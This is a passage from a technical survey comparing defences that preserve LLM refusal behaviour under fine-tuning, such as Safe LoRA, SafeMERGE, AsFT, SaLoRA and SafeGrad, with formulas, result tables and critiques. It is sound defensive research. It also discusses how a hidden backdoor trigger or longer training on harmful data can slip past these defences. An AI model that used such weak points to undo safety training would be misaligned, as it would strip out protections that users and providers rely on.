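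A limit on safety loss should also carry over between datasets better than Safe LoRA's settings do. Hsu and colleagues projected seven matrices for one dataset and all 64 for another, and a provider who doesn't know what is in the data can't tell how many to project. A limit on loss removes few changes from an update that barely affects the safety examples and many from a damaging one. The same ε may be too strict or too loose for a new model, though, because the loss on the same examples may have a different scale.

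Safe Delta's estimate of safety damage depends on the safety examples. Lu and colleagues want to cover both accidental and intentional damage, but a hidden trigger, like the three nonsense words that Qi and colleagues used, would be hard to detect with any such estimate. A provider's safety examples wouldn't contain those words, so a weight change that affected safety only when they were present could appear almost harmless. The quadratic formula also describes the loss near the aligned weights and becomes less accurate as the update grows.

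### Using the sign of a change: IRR and ASCENT

A penalty based on δᵢ² is the same for an increase and a decrease of equal size, so it can't distinguish a change that weakens refusal from one that strengthens it. Two related methods use the sign of δᵢ.

IRR (Identify, Remove and Recalibrate), described in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* by Wu, Lu and colleagues, is more similar to Safe Delta. It first identifies unsafe changes by combining sign disagreement with a Fisher score. Sign disagreement means that fine-tuning moved a weight the opposite way from a safety reference. The Fisher score is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to a weight, which measures how sensitive the model's answers are to that weight. IRR then removes the unsafe changes and uses the Hessian to recalibrate the ones it keeps, much as in the compensation step above. Wu and colleagues report a significant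 gain in safety after both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Unlike Safe Delta, IRR sorts changes into safe and unsafe ones, so the provider has to decide how many to remove instead of how much total loss to accept.

*ASCENT* (2026) applies the same idea to directions in the weight matrix. It breaks the part of the update that matters for safety into components cᵢ = uᵢᵀΔWvᵢ, where each pair of vectors uᵢ and vᵢ defines one direction, Eᵢ = uᵢvᵢᵀ. A positive component improves safety to first order, meaning on a straight-line estimate from the slope, and a negative one harms it. The method then looks for the update X that minimises

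½‖X − ΔW‖² + (λ/2) Σᵢ [−wᵢ⟨X, Eᵢ⟩]₊²,

where ⟨X, Eᵢ⟩ is the component of X along Eᵢ, wᵢ is the direction's importance for safety, and [·]₊ replaces negative numbers with zero. Only harmful components incur a penalty. If the directions are orthogonal and of unit length, the solution leaves every positive component alone and divides each negative one by 1 + λwᵢ². With λ = 4 and wᵢ = 1, a component of 0.3 stays at 0.3, and one of −0.3 shrinks to −0.06.

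CSULoRA shrinks blocks of the update with a similar formula, but it penalises anything outside the retained directions, whether or not it is harmful. *ASCENT* proves that its edit never lowers the first-order safety effect of the update. This guarantee is modest, because a fifth of the harmful component remains in the example, and the first-order estimate may have the wrong sign when the update is large.

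### Blending in a safer layer: SafeMERGE

SafeMERGE goes back to whole matrices and uses Safe LoRA's cosine test, with the same fast operator, to find the ones that deviate. The difference is in the repair. The provider first trains a second adapter on safety examples, starting from the same aligned model. When a matrix fails the test, the user's update ΔW_f gives way to a blend with the safety adapter's update ΔW_s:

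ΔW_merge = αΔW_f + (1 − α)ΔW_s.

With α = 0.7, one of the settings tested, each merged matrix combines 70% of the user's update with 30% of the safety update. Updates that pass the test stay unchanged.

The provider has to train a safety adapter, but needs only one for each aligned model and can reuse it for every customer. *SafeMERGE* describes training candidate adapters on 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 examples from a public dataset and keeping the one that gave the fewest harmful answers. Merging runs on a CPU and needs no further training.

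The main experiments fine-tuned four chat models with LoRA on two harmless datasets, GSM8K (school maths) and PubMedQA (biomedical questions). A classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, judged the models' answers to harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers on the DirectHarm test set after training on GSM8K. SafeInstruct is the defence called SafeInstr earlier.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | No defence | Safe LoRA | SafeInstruct | SafeMERGE |
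|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 5.0 | 27.8 | 10.2 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.3 | 28.3 | 15.1 | 12.5 | 8.8 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 18.2 | 25.3 | 22.3 | 13.7 | 8.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.2 | 22.1 | 19.4 | 12.5 | 10.1 |

SafeMERGE had the lowest rate on three models and tied with SafeInstruct on Llama-2. It did this without lowering maths performance. With SafeMERGE, Llama-3.1 scored 78.50% on GSM8K, compared with 78.24% after fine-tuning without a defence and 73.80% before fine-tuning.

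On the three newer models, SafeMERGE also ended below the rate from before fine-tuning. A method that only removes parts of the user's update would be unlikely to do this, since removing the whole update just restores the aligned model. SafeMERGE did so because its safety adapter adds refusal training that the aligned model never had. This makes the comparison with Safe LoRA uneven, since SafeMERGE and SafeInstruct both learned from safety examples and Safe LoRA did not. A fairer control would add the safety adapter to every matrix, or apply Safe LoRA to a model that already included the adapter.

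SafeMERGE led on PubMedQA with one exception. On Llama-2, RESTA, which subtracts the weight changes associated with an unsafe model, reduced unsafe answers from 12.5% to 5.8%, while SafeMERGE reduced them to 8.1%. But RESTA also lowered accuracy from 72.6% to 57.1%, close to Llama-2's 55.2% before fine-tuning. SafeMERGE kept accuracy at 72.2%.

*SafeMERGE* reports that the best thresholds fell between 0.6 and 0.8, with Qwen-2 lowest at 0.65 and Llama-3.1 highest at 0.75. This range is narrower than Safe LoRA users have reported. The reason may be that mistakes do less damage with merging. A matrix that fails the test by mistake still keeps most of its update, whereas Safe LoRA could remove nearly all of it.

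*SafeMERGE* also compares the cosine test with a test based on Euclidean distance, which depends on how far the weights have moved as well as on the direction. On Llama-3.1, the distance test left 17.4% of answers unsafe and cut the maths score to 42.1%, and the paper concludes that cosine is the more reliable sign of lost safety. But that maths score is over 30 points below the model's score before fine-tuning, so the edit damaged maths ability the model already had. A badly chosen distance threshold could have caused this as easily as a flaw in distance itself.

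A simpler repair would delete the deviating adapter layers, which is equivalent to setting both α and ΔW_s to zero in the blending formula. The provider needs no safety adapter, but loses everything the user's training put into those layers. The model also can't become safer than it was at the start, except by chance.

### Editing selected neurons: MSCP

Han, Zhao and colleagues (2025) narrow the edit further in *Multi-Level Safety Continual Projection for Fine-Tuned Large Language Models without Retraining*. Their method, MSCP, applies a projection like Safe LoRA's only to a small set of neurons that seem to matter for refusing harmful requests but little for anything else.

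To choose neurons, MSCP runs 100 harmful prompts with safe answers and 100 harmless prompts through the model. It scores each neuron by multiplying the sum of its weights by its average activation. It then selects the neurons that score highest on the harmful prompts, except those that also score highly on the harmless ones. It selects more neurons in the layers where the aligned model starts to separate the two kinds of prompt much more sharply than the base model does. In Llama-3.1-8B these are layers 10 to 15, about a third of the way through the network.

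The scoring rule is crude because it adds a neuron's weights with their signs. Large positive and negative weights can cancel out, so even an important neuron can score near zero and not be selected.

For the chosen neurons, MSCP multiplies the LoRA matrix B by

W_safe = VVᵀ/Dim(V),

where V is again the alignment matrix. This is Safe LoRA's fast operator with a different divisor: the dimension of V instead of its norm. The change can matter a great deal. Suppose V is 4,096 by 4,096 and its entries have a typical size of 0.001, a figure chosen only for illustration. Then ‖V‖ is about 4.1, and no direction in the update can keep more than ‖V‖²/4,096, or 0.4%, of its length. With numbers like these, MSCP would in effect erase the chosen neurons' updates, and its success would be evidence for the choice of neurons, with the direction of projection playing almost no part.

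Han and colleagues tested MSCP on 100 harmful prompts, with GPT-4o rating the answers from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most unsafe. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on Alpaca, MSCP edited 5.38% of the parameters and lowered the average rating from 2.94 to 1.02. Safe LoRA edited 10% and lowered it to 1.55. On a Qwen model, the rating fell from 2.28 to 1.37 with MSCP and to 1.95 with Safe LoRA.

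MSCP's advantage over Safe LoRA was smaller after training on GSM8K. MSCP lowered the Llama model's harmfulness rating from 3.95 to 1.94, and Safe LoRA lowered it to 2.18. Maths accuracy fell from 54.2% to 53.2% with MSCP and to 52.2% with Safe LoRA. The phrase-based ASR was still 45% with MSCP, so many answers contained no standard refusal, even though GPT-4o rated the average answer as fairly safe.

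The same tests included a baseline that prunes safety-relevant neurons. It worked nearly as well as Safe LoRA on the Llama model trained on Alpaca, with a rating of 1.79. It did worse on the maths-trained model, where the rating was 3.28 and ASR rose from 58% to 65%. Pruning was evidently a less dependable repair than projection.

MSCP can also add protection against one kind of harm at a time. The provider repeats the search with prompts on a new topic and changes only neurons that earlier rounds did not edit. Covering terrorism after three earlier rounds required editing only 0.75% of the parameters. The effects on other topics were mixed. For privacy, GPT-4o's rating improved from 2.36 to 1.27 over all the rounds, but ASR fell from 34% to 14% after the first round and then rose to 36%. A provider adding topics this way would have to retest the earlier ones each time.

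### Safe LoRA in other researchers' tests

Safe LoRA looks weaker in these comparisons than in the paper that introduced it. *SafeMERGE* reports that, on GSM8K, Safe LoRA reversed just over three quarters of the rise in unsafe answers for the two Llama models, but only 42% for Qwen-2 and 34% for Qwen-2.5. The researchers who ran these tests had a competing method to promote, which may have affected how carefully they tuned Safe LoRA. Han and colleagues let it edit 10% or 11% of the parameters, which is close to the share of matrices that worked well for Llama-2 in the original experiments, but Llama-3 needed about 35% in those experiments.

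Ruellan and Benavides-Prado provide a useful check on Safe LoRA because they mainly study replay, which mixes earlier examples into later training. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on several tasks in sequence and applied Safe LoRA with a threshold of 0.5. On Llama, the average attack success rate fell from 38.3% to 20.3%, still well above the 5.8% before fine-tuning. Refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts rose from 11.1% to 43.7%.

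Ruellan and Benavides-Prado saw the same trade-off with replay. A projection could produce this pattern if it undid part of the update without singling out the harmful part, because it would restore any over-refusal in the aligned model along with the refusals of harmful requests. The main *SafeMERGE* and MSCP comparisons measure general ability and answer quality but not over-refusal, so they could miss the same side effect in either method.

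On Mistral, Safe LoRA with a threshold of 0.5 did not lower ASR, which was 72.4% with it and 69.6% without it. In a separate run, raising the threshold to 1.0 lowered ASR from 77.5% to 50.4%. Mistral scored about the same before fine-tuning (52.1%), so even the strictest setting only restored the model's original, poor level of safety. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado caution against drawing conclusions from a single shared threshold. Their results and the competitors' both show that a setting that works on one model family can fail on another.

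### How the repairs compare

All the methods in the table need the fine-tuned and aligned weights. The third column lists what else each one requires.

| Method | What it edits | What else it needs | What it assumes about the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | Whole matrices with a low cosine | Base model | Harmful updates depart from the direction of alignment training |
| CSULoRA | Parts of every matrix outside the strongest alignment directions | Base model | Harm lies mostly outside those directions |
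| Safe Delta | Individual weight changes, plus a compensation vector | A way to estimate safety loss, normally safety examples | The useful changes fit within the safety limit, and the estimate still holds at the update's size |
| IRR | Changes identified as unsafe, then the remaining ones | Safety reference and safety examples | Sign and sensitivity together reveal the harmful changes |
| ASCENT | Components with a negative effect on safety | First-order estimate of the effect on safety | The update is small enough for a straight-line estimate |
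| SafeMERGE | Whole matrices with a low cosine, blended with a safety adapter | Base model and 100 to 2,500 safety examples | As for Safe LoRA, and the two adapters can be averaged without harming the task |
| Layer deletion | Whole adapter layers that deviate | A test for deviation | The deviating layers contain little that the task needs |
| MSCP | The updates of selected neurons | Base model, 100 harmful prompts with safe answers and 100 harmless prompts | Harm is concentrated in neurons that ordinary tasks use little |

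## Constraining the update while training runs

A repair made after fine-tuning can remove harmful weight changes, but it can't retrain the other weights to compensate for their removal. If a provider constrains the update during training, the optimiser can search for a way to learn the task within that constraint.

Constraining the update during training can fit the task better than correcting it afterwards, as an example with two weights shows. Let x and y be the changes to the weights, let the task loss be (x + y − 1)², and suppose that changing y weakens refusal. Ordinary training starts at (0, 0), moves both weights equally and stops at (0.5, 0.5), where the loss is zero. Undoing the change to y afterwards leaves (0.5, 0) and raises the loss to 0.25. Training with y held at zero ends at (1, 0), where the loss is zero and refusal is intact. If the task depended on y alone, neither approach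 could learn it without weakening refusal.

### Penalising movement away from alignment: AsFT

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, add a penalty to the user's training loss. They start from the same alignment matrix V as Safe LoRA. With C for the projection onto V's column space, the training loss becomes

L = L_task + λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖².

The matrix I − C isolates the part of the update that lies outside the column space. Updates inside that space are not penalised, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on the part outside it. The method needs no safety examples.

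A penalty reduces movement without preventing it. Suppose the task loss falls by 0.2 for each unit of movement in a penalised direction. With λ = 1, movement stops at a distance of 0.1, where the slope of the penalty (2λ times the distance) equals the slope of the task loss. With λ = 10, it stops at 0.01.

In their main tests, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat for 10 epochs on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, using LoRA of rank 8 and λ = 1. The table shows the percentage of answers to unseen harmful requests that a judge model rated unsafe, and the effect on the task score.

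| Task data | No defence | Safe LoRA | AsFT | Task score, no defence → AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNEWS (news topics) | 17.6 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 84.3 → 84.3 |
| SST2 (sentiment) | 48.0 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 94.5 → 93.3 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 56.0 | 36.0 | 14.4 | 23.8 → 26.0 |
| AlpacaEval (instructions) | 20.4 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 49.8 → 58.9 |

AsFT was also less affected by larger datasets. When Yang and colleagues increased the AGNEWS set from 500 to 2,500 examples, Safe LoRA's rate of unsafe answers rose from 2.8% to 8.8%, while AsFT's stayed between 1.6% and 4.0%. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AsFT cut the rate from 73.6% to 15.2%, compared with 26.4% for Safe LoRA.

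It is less clear that the choice of direction produces these results. AsFT inherits the difficulty with Safe LoRA's exact operator, which is the identity matrix when V is invertible and would make the penalty always zero. Yang and colleagues use the fast operator instead, so the penalty depends on the size of V. By the algebra used earlier for Safe LoRA, a unit of movement along V's i-th principal output direction then costs

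λ(1 − σᵢ²/‖V‖)².

For V = diag(3, 1) and λ = 1, the penalty on a unit update is 3.41 in the direction that alignment training changed most and 0.47 in the other, the reverse of the intended order. For a V ten times smaller, the penalties are 0.51 and 0.94, which is the intended order. As V shrinks further, both approach 1, so the penalty is close to λ‖ΔW‖² and pulls the update towards zero whatever its direction.

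Yang and colleagues support their choice of direction with two measurements. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10 to 500 purely harmful examples, the updates had an average cosine of only 0.0006 with V, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. But two random 4,096 by 4,096 matrices typically have a cosine of about 0.0002 in magnitude, so nearly any update would look orthogonal to V. The reported 0.0085 is hard to reconcile with this calculation.

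In the other, more informative measurement, Yang and colleagues moved the weights along a single direction until safety failed. Llama-2 stayed safe 13 times as far along V as along a harmful update, and the ratio was 44 for Qwen-2 and 67 for Gemma-2. This shows that V is a safe direction, but not that other directions are generally harmful. AsFT builds on earlier work by Peng and colleagues, who found that models stay safe under random changes to their weights up to a certain size. Random changes are almost orthogonal to V, so AsFT must also penalise many harmless directions.

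In an ablation, Yang and colleagues penalised ‖CΔW‖² instead, which restricts movement along the alignment directions. The rate of unsafe answers stayed high for every λ they tried, and they concluded that the direction of the constraint matters. But if V is small, CΔW is much smaller than ΔW, so this penalty would barely restrain the update, and the two penalties could differ in strength as much as in direction.

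Tests by other researchers give conflicting results on how strongly AsFT restrains training. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K for 3 epochs, with no harmful data. They measured the attack success rate over direct harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get round refusal). AsFT lowered this rate from 20.78% to 5.27%, but maths accuracy fell from 41.17% to 19.71%. On Gemma-2-9B, accuracy fell from 69.75% to 36.62%, with almost no gain in safety. On Qwen-2.5-7B, accuracy rose by about four points and safety barely changed.

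In these tests, Safe Delta's accuracy on Llama-2-7B was 19.79%, almost the same as AsFT's, and both methods scored 28.43% on Llama-2-13B. Two such different methods would be likely to score this similarly if both had undone nearly all of the training. Kim and colleagues were promoting their own method and may not have found the best settings for Safe Delta or AsFT.

In contrast, Seth and colleagues found that AsFT barely improved on undefended training after one epoch on harmless data, and that it did not work consistently across model families. These were single runs. The results may conflict because the penalty's strength varies with the size of V, which could make it too weak on one model and too strong on another, though differences in implementation could also explain the conflict. Yang and colleagues report that any λ from 0.1 to 10 works well, but a provider should still tune λ for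 each model and compare the task score with that of undefended training.

### Protecting the response to harmful prompts: SaLoRA

*SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) protects the model's internal activations instead of a direction in its weights. Despite the similar name, it is a different method from Safe LoRA and doesn't require the base model.

Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat to tell harmful prompts with safe replies from harmless ones. When they applied it to the model after ordinary LoRA training, the classifier's accuracy fell by more than 10% in each layer. They concluded that fine-tuning changes the features that trigger refusal, and set out to keep new features from overlapping with those features.

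For each layer, the provider runs about 300 harmful prompts with safe replies through the aligned model and collects the layer's outputs, WX. The 32 strongest directions in these outputs form the columns of a matrix U. During training, the layer computes

Wx + CBAx, where C = I − UUᵀ.

Training updates A and B but keeps the matrix C fixed. Since UᵀC = 0, the adapter can't add anything along the 32 protected directions for any input x. After training, the provider multiplies B by C once, so the finished adapter has the usual form.

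SaLoRA keeps the adapter from changing a layer's strongest output directions on harmful prompts, but the adapter can still change the other directions. Training earlier layers can also change the layer's input x, which would alter Wx. The method therefore assumes that the strongest directions are the ones that matter for refusal and that changes from earlier layers do little harm.

Projecting the adapter's output also makes training harder. To compensate, Li and colleagues start A and B from directions that matter for the user's task, which they estimate from a sample of the user's data. They subtract the starting value CB₀A₀ from W so the model initially behaves exactly as before. When they used LoRA's ordinary starting values instead, average accuracy on commonsense questions fell below that of plain LoRA.

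In the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained four chat models on Alpaca for one epoch, with no harmful examples mixed in. Llama-Guard-3-8B classified the models' answers to harmful requests as safe or unsafe. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers with adapters of rank 32.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0 | 31.7 | 14.5 | 4.4 |
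| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.0 | 13.8 | 9.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4 | 8.7 | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 47.8 | 71.7 | 66.7 | 36.5 |

SaLoRA did much better than Safe LoRA on all four models. The test favoured it somewhat, because Li and colleagues built the protected directions from 70% of one set of harmful prompts, AdvBench, and tested on the remaining 30%. A provider would want to see the same result on harmful requests from a different source. The main experiment also used no harmful training data, so it gives little evidence of how well SaLoRA would work for the company with harmful exchanges hidden in its customer chats.

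Mistral was safer after training than before, and preserving its features alone wouldn't explain the improvement. Li and colleagues suggest that its safety features became relatively stronger as training weakened others.

SaLoRA maintained task performance in a separate test on 15,000 commonsense questions. With rank-64 adapters on Llama-2-7B-Chat, it averaged 65.7% accuracy, compared with 62.8% for LoRA, and gave 0.7% unsafe answers, compared with 8.5% for LoRA.

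Vishnubhotla and colleagues warn against comparing SaLoRA's published figures with those in the original Safe LoRA paper. The two papers differ in the layers trained, the adapter rank, the learning rate, the number of epochs, the harmful questions and the judge. The comparison in the table avoids most of these differences, though Li and colleagues had to choose Safe LoRA's settings themselves.

### Null spaces and coupled constraints: GuardSpace and CWAC

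SaLoRA blocks certain outputs for every input. A null-space restriction works from the other side, by blocking every change in output for certain inputs. Kim and colleagues place GuardSpace in this family: it projects low-rank updates into null spaces derived from activations. If the columns of X are a layer's inputs on harmful prompts, and P is a projection with PX = 0, the restricted update is

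ΔW = BAP, so that ΔWX = BAPX = 0.

The layer then gives the same output as before for every input in X, but the adapter can still change its output for other inputs. GuardSpace combines this restriction with a protected subspace in the weights. One way to write the combination is W = W_s + W_r, where W_s is the part that matters for safety. Training leaves W_s fixed and adds BAP to W_r. GuardSpace may split the weights differently.

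An exact null space is often unavailable. A few hundred prompts contain many thousands of tokens, enough for their activations to span all 4,096 input dimensions. Only P = 0 then satisfies PX = 0. The provider has to treat directions with little activation as if they had none, so updates along them can still change the layer's response to harmful prompts. Kim and colleagues found that activations on safety examples in Llama-2-7B-Chat were concentrated in relatively few directions, so this change may be small.

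The restriction can also fail when earlier layers change. Suppose a harmful prompt gives a layer the input (1, 0), and the update to that layer's weights has columns (0, 0) and (0, 2). The update does not affect the layer's output for this prompt. If training then alters an earlier layer so that the same prompt gives the input (1, 0.1), the update changes the output by (0, 0.2), even though it still satisfies the original restriction.

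CWAC (2026) constrains weights and activations together, which could catch a shift like this one. With Q for the projection onto protected weight directions and h(X) for the activations on safety prompts, a simple coupled constraint would minimise

L_task + μ‖h(X; W + ΔW) − h(X; W)‖² subject to QΔW = 0.

The μ-weighted term would penalise the activation shift in the example, while the weight constraint would still apply to prompts missing from X. CWAC may use different terms or impose both parts as hard limits.

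There is less evidence for GuardSpace and CWAC than for AsFT or SaLoRA. Seth and colleagues report that GuardSpace was tested on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, and that CWAC was compared only with other training-time constraints. Kim and colleagues include neither method in their main comparison.

Results for Kim and colleagues' own method, WSR-Tune, give some indication of how much activation-based directions help. WSR-Tune rewrites each weight matrix in coordinates based on the layer's inputs for safety examples, then freezes the 10% of coefficients to which the safety loss is most sensitive. After 3 epochs on GSM8K, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 20.78% without a defence. Freezing important weights in the original coordinates reduced this to 9.17%, with a maths accuracy of 40.41%. WSR-Tune reduced it to 6.90%, with an accuracy of 38.99%. Most of the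 improvement therefore did not require the new coordinates, which lowered the attack success rate by about two more points and accuracy by more than one point.

### Removing the conflict from each step: SafeGrad

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) computes two gradients at every training step, one from the user's data and one from a batch of safety examples, instead of protecting a fixed set of directions. A gradient points in the direction a loss rises fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. If the dot product of the two gradients is negative, a step that improves the task makes safety worse.

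In that case, SafeGrad removes the conflicting part of the task gradient g_t. With g_s for the safety gradient, the rest is

g′ = g_t − (g_t · g_s / ‖g_s‖²) g_s.

If the dot product is zero or positive, g′ = g_t. SafeGrad then adds the safety gradient, scaled by ρ, and changes the model's weights by −η(g′ + ρg_s), where η is the learning rate.

Take g_t = (4, 0) and g_s = (−1, 1). Their dot product is −4, so they conflict. Since ‖g_s‖² = 2, the projection gives

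g′ = (4, 0) + 2 × (−1, 1) = (2, 2).

The dot product of (2, 2) and (−1, 1) is zero, so a small step along −g′ leaves the safety loss unchanged. The table compares this step with other possible steps at a learning rate of 0.1, with each change in loss estimated from the slopes alone.

| Gradient used | Vector | Change in task loss | Change in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task gradient alone | (4, 0) | −1.6 | +0.4 |
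| Sum of both gradients | (3, 1) | −1.2 | +0.2 |
| Projected task gradient | (2, 2) | −0.8 | 0 |
| SafeGrad with ρ = 1 | (1, 3) | −0.4 | −0.2 |

Adding the gradients still makes safety worse here because the task gradient is stronger. SafeGrad improves both losses, but progress on the task is only a quarter of what it would be without the defence.

Yi and colleagues measure safety by how far the model's output probabilities on the safety examples have moved from those of the original aligned model:

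L_s = average of KL(p_aligned ‖ p_current).

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they move apart. Matching the distributions gives the model more to learn from than a refusal text alone, because it covers the probability of every possible next token. With 10 safety examples, 4.6% of answers were unsafe, compared with 31.5% when Yi and colleagues trained on the refusal texts instead.

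In their standard experiment, Yi and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B-IT for 10 epochs on 1,000 examples from SST2, with a harmful fraction of 0.1 and 100 safety examples. SafeGrad reduced the share of unsafe answers from 51.0% to 3.9%, while accuracy fell from 94.15% to 93.58%. SafeInstr left 16.7% of answers unsafe. The harmful training examples, the safety examples and the test requests all came from versions of the same dataset, BeaverTails, so SafeGrad may work less well against unfamiliar kinds of harm.

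The projection may account for only part of this protection. With a harmful fraction of 0.25, the average cosine between the two gradients was −0.05. Removing a conflict of that size leaves 99.9% of the task gradient's length. These small corrections could add up over 1,000 training steps, and individual batches may conflict more strongly than the average. But SafeGrad also adds a safety gradient at every step, which would preserve refusal even without the projection. Training with the same safety term but no projection would show how much each contributes.

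The guarantee that a projected step does not increase the safety loss also applies only to small steps of plain gradient descent. Yi and colleagues trained with AdamW, a common optimiser that rescales each coordinate using past gradients. In the example, halving the second coordinate of (2, 2) gives (2, 1), which has a dot product of −1 with the safety gradient, so a step along −(2, 1) would increase the safety loss despite the projection.

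The outside evidence is more favourable to SafeGrad than to AsFT. In a test by Seth and colleagues, a Llama-3.1-8B model refused 80.3% of harmful requests before fine-tuning on legal data, 51.9% after fine-tuning without a defence, and 93.6% after fine-tuning with SafeGrad. The published results sometimes label this last entry "SafeGrad/Vaccine", and Vaccine is a separate defence, so the result may not reflect SafeGrad alone. The model also refused more than it did before fine-tuning, so it needs to be checked for over-refusal.

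### Correcting the weights after a task step: SPARD

SPARD (May 2026) lets the task step go ahead and then corrects the weights if they break a safety constraint. Kim and colleagues describe it as a method that selects safety examples and applies corrective updates. With L_s for the loss on the selected examples and ε for its limit, each correction should bring the weights back to the nearest point where L_s ≤ ε. If g_s is the gradient of L_s, the standard first-order formula is

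θ ← θ − max(0, L_s − ε) g_s / ‖g_s‖².

Suppose the safety loss is 0.5, the limit is 0.3 and g_s = (−1, 1). The correction moves the weights by (0.1, −0.1), which lowers the estimated loss by 0.2, to the limit. A loss of 0.25 would have needed no correction. SPARD may use a different solver for this projection, but any method of this kind needs both the current safety loss and its slope.

SafeGrad would remove the conflicting part of a task step even if the safety loss were still low. A SPARD-style constraint allows some loss of safety up to the limit, which leaves more room to learn the task. It can also correct damage that has built up over many slightly harmful steps. But the provider has to choose ε, and a first-order correction can be much too large where the safety gradient is small. With ‖g_s‖ = 0.1, the same excess of 0.2 would require a step of length 2.

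The choice of safety examples determines what the constraint protects. Examples that suit the user's data may catch the most likely damage but could miss a fall in refusals on other topics. Kim and colleagues did not include SPARD in their main comparison, so their results don't show how it compares with AsFT.

### What the constraints cost

All six methods need the user's data, control of the training run, and time. Seth and colleagues estimate that training-time defences take hours, because the provider has to repeat the fine-tuning from the aligned model.

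The table compares their other requirements. The entries for GuardSpace, CWAC and SPARD follow from the general forms above.

| Method | Extra data or models | Extra work | Assumption about the user's update |
|---|---|---|---|
| AsFT | Base model | One penalty at each step | The task can learn without moving far from the alignment directions |
| SaLoRA | About 300 harmful prompts with safe replies | One analysis of activations before training, plus a fixed projection | The task doesn't need the protected output directions |
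| GuardSpace | Safety prompts | An analysis of activations, plus a projection of the adapter | The task can learn through inputs that harmful prompts rarely use |
| CWAC | Safety prompts | Constraints on weights and on activations | The task can learn within both constraints |
| SafeGrad | 10 to 200 safety examples in tests, and a copy of the aligned model | A second gradient and a reference calculation at each step | Harm appears as a conflict with the safety examples |
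| SPARD | Selected safety examples | Safety checks and corrections between task steps | The selected examples reveal the harm, and the task can succeed within the limit |

SaLoRA takes slightly longer than LoRA. When Li and colleagues trained for one epoch on Alpaca with an Nvidia A100, SaLoRA took 0.12 hours to prepare and 2.98 hours to train, compared with 2.95 hours for LoRA.

SafeGrad takes much more computing power. Yi and colleagues multiplied GPU memory by running time and got 7.32 gigabyte-hours for an undefended run and 27.71 for SafeGrad, nearly four times as much. Replacing the KL loss with ordinary training on refusals removed the need for the reference model and reduced the total to 14.43. With a harmful fraction of 0.2, this lighter version left 11.7% of answers unsafe, compared with 4.4% for the full one.

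AsFT doesn't require the provider to collect safety data, but it may reduce task performance. In tests by Kim and colleagues, it lowered Llama-2-7B's maths accuracy by more than 21 points. Yang and colleagues found no loss on AGNEWS, but a classification task like this is probably too easy to reveal such a problem. SafeGrad also lost little accuracy on SST2, and its average accuracy on GSM8K was 66.2%, compared with 60.0% for undefended training on the same mixtures of useful and harmful data.

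### Directions set once or refreshed

AsFT computes its alignment directions before training and never changes them. SaLoRA does the same with its 32 output directions per layer. GuardSpace would also keep its directions fixed if it took them only from the aligned model's activations. Fixed directions take little compute, but they describe the model as it was at the start of training.

This can fail when the safety loss is curved. Let x and y be two weight changes, and let the safety loss be ½(y − x²)². At the aligned model, (0, 0), the loss is sensitive only to y, so a method that sets its directions once, at the start, would protect y and leave x free. With y held at 0, the safety loss is 0.00005 at x = 0.1 but 0.5 at x = 1, so protecting y keeps the loss low only near the aligned model.

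SafeGrad computes a new safety gradient at every step. At (1, 0) in this example, that gradient is (2, −1), so SafeGrad would remove the conflicting part of any further task step that increased x alone. A SPARD-style correction would also use the current gradient. A coupled constraint like the one given for CWAC can combine fixed weight directions with activations measured again during training.

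SafeGrad updates its directions during training but draws on the same safety examples throughout. If its safety batches are as large as the user's, it uses each of its 100 examples about 100 times in the standard run. The model could keep its original answers to those prompts and still change its answers to others. However, in Yi and colleagues' test, protection extended to 1,000 other requests from the same dataset, even with only 10 safety examples.

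## What happens when the user trains for longer

Most of the tests described so far trained each model for one fixed length of time, but users might stop after a single epoch or continue until the task score stops improving. Longer training usually makes the update larger and can also change its direction, so a defence tuned on short runs may have to handle a very different update.

Lee and colleagues measured this growth when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmful examples. The average norm of the update to a weight matrix rose from 0.202 after one epoch to 0.697 after eight, a factor of 3.45. The derivations below use that factor as an example. They follow from the formulas given earlier, and neither the Safe LoRA paper nor the Safe Delta paper reports them.

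### How a larger update affects each defence

Safe LoRA's cosine test ignores the size of an update. If longer training only makes each update larger, without changing its direction, Safe LoRA projects the same matrices as before. Whether or not an update is projected, what remains of it grows by the same factor as the original update.

This matters if refusal fails once the harmful part of the update passes a certain size. Peng and colleagues found that models stay safe under random weight changes up to a limit, which makes such a threshold plausible. Suppose the limit is 0.1, the harmful part has norm 0.2 after one epoch, and the projection keeps a fifth of it, leaving 0.04. The repaired model still refuses. After eight epochs the harmful part is 0.69 and the projection leaves 0.138, so refusal fails. In this example, the projection raises the amount of harmful change needed to break refusal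 from 0.1 to 0.5, but a user who trains for long enough can still exceed it.

CSULoRA behaves the same way, because its penalties depend only on how the update's energy divides between the blocks. In SafeMERGE, longer training also dilutes the safety adapter, which doesn't grow with the user's update. If α = 0.7 and the user's update and the safety update both have norm 0.2, the merged matrix combines 0.14 of the user's update with 0.06 of the safety update, a ratio of about 2.3 to 1. If the norm of the user's update grows to 0.69, the ratio becomes 8 to 1.

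A real update also changes direction during training, which can move a matrix's cosine above or below the threshold, so longer training could make Safe LoRA project more matrices or fewer.

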